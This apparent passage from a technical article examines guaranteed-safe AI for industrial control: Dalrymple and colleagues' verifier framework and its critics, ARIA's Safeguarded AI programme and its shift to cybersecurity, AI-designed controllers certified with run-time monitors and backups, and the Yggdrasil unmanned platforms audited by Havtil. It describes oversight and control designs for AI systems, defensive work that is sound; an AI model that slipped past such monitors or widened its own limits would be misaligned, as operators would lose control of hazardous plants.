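The heated vessel from the section on filters has a simple version of all three components. Its world model is the set of heating rates, its specification is the 180 °C limit, and its verifier is the arithmetic that sets 163 °C as the highest temperature at which full heat is allowed. Dalrymple and colleagues call such specifications routine in controller design. They grade each component on a scale, and for strong guarantees they require a verifier in the top three of eleven levels. These three levels range from a known measure of how much of the system remains unchecked to a proof short enough for people to read.

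Difficulties begin when the AI's task is open-ended. A rule that a chatbot should never give harmful advice has no agreed mathematical form, and a world model used to judge harm would have to include many facts about people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do. The verifier would then have to show that the AI is safe in each case. This is sound, but it could be so restrictive that a robot is never allowed to move when a fitter might be anywhere in the room.

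The guarantee is also only as good as the model. By Dalrymple and colleagues' own formula, if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.001 and 288 steps, the result is 75%, the same as for the fallible AI above. A correct proof about a slightly unreliable model can therefore give no stronger guarantee for a day's operation than an unproven controller that is right 99.9% of the time.

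Critics have focused on this weakness. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the sets of rules we have for physics, chemistry and biology are far from complete, and that a prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, treats these as the two most substantive published critiques.

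Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That is a good answer for process plants, where a hazard study already consists of written assumptions that people can dispute. They argue less convincingly that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. That may hold for an AI that carries out such plans, but an AI can cause an ordinary industrial accident without an accurate model of anything, for example by opening the wrong valve.

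Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* claims more fundamental limits, including a proof that even simplified forms of an AI checking its own meaning are NP-complete. No known method solves every large problem of that type quickly, but some cases can still be solved. Verifying neural networks like those for ACAS Xu is also NP-complete, yet researchers have settled many questions about small networks.

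Learning the world model from data makes the problem harder. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions don't guarantee that a model is safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates. The early networks in the building trials, for example, predicted accurately but were useless for choosing settings.

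Researchers disagree about whether neural networks belong in such a model at all. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a certifiable system needs a workable theory of the whole, including its world model, so the world model must consist of symbolic AI or conventional software. Ammann wants to keep neural networks and have AI search for certificates, which are compact mathematical objects, such as barrier functions, whose existence proves a property and which are much easier to check than to find. Either approach could work for a reactor with a handful of measured variables, but when the input is a shift log, it is hard to see what property a certificate could prove.

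### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was supposed to provide the largest test of these ideas. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check other AI agents and give guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme was meant to demonstrate this on real physical systems.

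ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has mostly dropped its plan to develop specialised AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the competition for a team to do this work because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to supply many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who has since taken over as programme director, writes that the £18 million set aside for the work went to software tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

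ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page puts the programme's total funding at £59 million and lists eight new projects, all in cybersecurity. ARIA dropped its planned second call for physical applications, but the projects from the first phase will run to their scheduled end. The programme closes at the end of 2027. Ammann still hopes to move into energy, transport and industrial processes as the tools mature, and has not ruled out another call in 2027.

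Plant owners therefore shouldn't expect a demonstration soon, though the method hasn't been shown to fail on plants, because nobody has tried it on one at scale. The turn to cybersecurity may help owners indirectly. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for connections in power grids and water systems, which would protect the separation that bounded operation relies on. Ammann cites a precedent from an American military programme, in which verified software withstood sustained attack tests on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. That result concerned intruders, however, and a verified program can still overheat a reactor if its model of the reactor is wrong.

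### General models as designers of controllers

ARIA's tools suggest a way to use a general model without letting it run the plant. The model designs a controller, other software checks the design, and only the finished controller goes into service. Ammann describes the product as a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, certified together. This is the Simplex arrangement described earlier, with AI doing much of the engineering.

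For the heated vessel, a general model might write the heater program along with a proof that no sequence of commands can heat the vessel above 180 °C. The proof can be easy to check even though finding it may take enormous effort. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. An engineer can then trust the result without trusting the model, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

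Those assumptions then need most of the attention. The checker can confirm that 163 plus 10 plus 6 plus 1 makes 180, but not that full heat adds 2 °C a minute. As proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so Ammann plans tools that help people examine them. If the same general model writes the controller, the specification and the tests, a single misunderstanding could affect all three, so at least the specification should come from the plant's own engineers.

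This division of labour also makes it possible to review the general model's decisions. If the model controlled the plant directly and made a decision every five minutes, it would make 105,120 a year, too many for anyone to review. A model that redesigns the controller every quarter makes four large decisions a year, and engineers can spend weeks on each. The finished controller doesn't change when the hosting company updates the general model, and its response times can be short and predictable. It still won't account for anything that nobody designed it for, so this approach reduces engineering costs but doesn't provide judgement during upsets.

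Tuning works similarly. A general model could study a month of records and propose raising the reactor's temperature ceiling by one degree, and the proposal would go through the plant's ordinary procedure for changes. Supervision is riskier because it happens while the plant is running. A reasonable rule would let the supervising model immediately narrow the envelope or switch off a controller, but never widen any limit. A mistaken intervention would then usually only reduce production. Even narrowing needs a lower temperature limit, because the reactor is dangerous below 145 °C as well as above 180 °C.

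### A field without a permanent crew

If bounded systems multiply, they might eventually run a whole site with nobody on it. The most ambitious current plan is for Yggdrasil, a group of oil and gas fields more than 150 kilometres off Norway, where Aker BP is building three platforms that it intends to control from a room in Stavanger. Offshore's *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil project* reported in summer 2026 that start-up remained on track for 2027 and that the project would cost $12.5 to 13 billion.

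Two of the platforms, Munin and Hugin B, will normally have no crew. The third, Hugin A, will have a crew for its first years, and Aker BP hopes to leave it empty for four weeks out of six after that. Aker Solutions' *Successful robotics pilot boosts remote capabilities in Yggdrasil development* describes robots that Aker BP is testing on another platform for this purpose. According to Ulstein's *Yggdrasil defining the future of oil and gas* (2026), the plan combines the unmanned platforms with ships that let workers walk onto them.

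The long-term aim for Yggdrasil is a "one-button start-up", in which one command starts pumps, compressors and wells in the right order. Such automated sequences are closer to conventional programming than to a general model. The AI planned for Yggdrasil is mostly advisory, such as anomaly alerts and shift plans. In the trade magazine POWER, an executive of the supplier Siemens Energy insists that people must keep final authority and treats full autonomy as a distant goal.

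An explosion on an empty platform would kill nobody, so owners could reasonably accept more automation there than on a crowded one, although a spill would be just as bad for the sea. If Hugin A is empty for two-thirds of the time but maintenance is concentrated in the remaining third, workers will be aboard for much of the riskiest work, and the risk to them will fall by less than two-thirds.

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, audited the project in May 2026 and counted about 1,800 automated sequences, most of them for well operations (Havtil, 2026). Aker BP had tried out individual sequences in a simulator, which Havtil considered useful for finding errors early. But the company had no written criteria for qualifying the sequences, and it had not tested how operators would cope when several ran in parallel. The 1,800 sequences form about 1.6 million possible pairs, too many to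 test them all, so engineers will have to decide which sequences may run together.

The staffing plan makes this more pressing, because two operators will eventually be expected to monitor the whole area and deal with any faults and accidents. A 2025 study identified high workload as a risk, even though it assumed that the digital tools still under development would work as intended. Havtil also pointed out that the platforms depend on power and communications from shore, and that losing either could directly affect the ability to bring them to a safe state. But Aker BP told the auditors that its process-shutdown functions share no equipment with process control.

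Havtil recorded four breaches of the rules, including the missing criteria for the sequences and too little employee involvement in the digital projects. It gave Aker BP, rather than any software supplier, until 31 August to explain how it would correct them.
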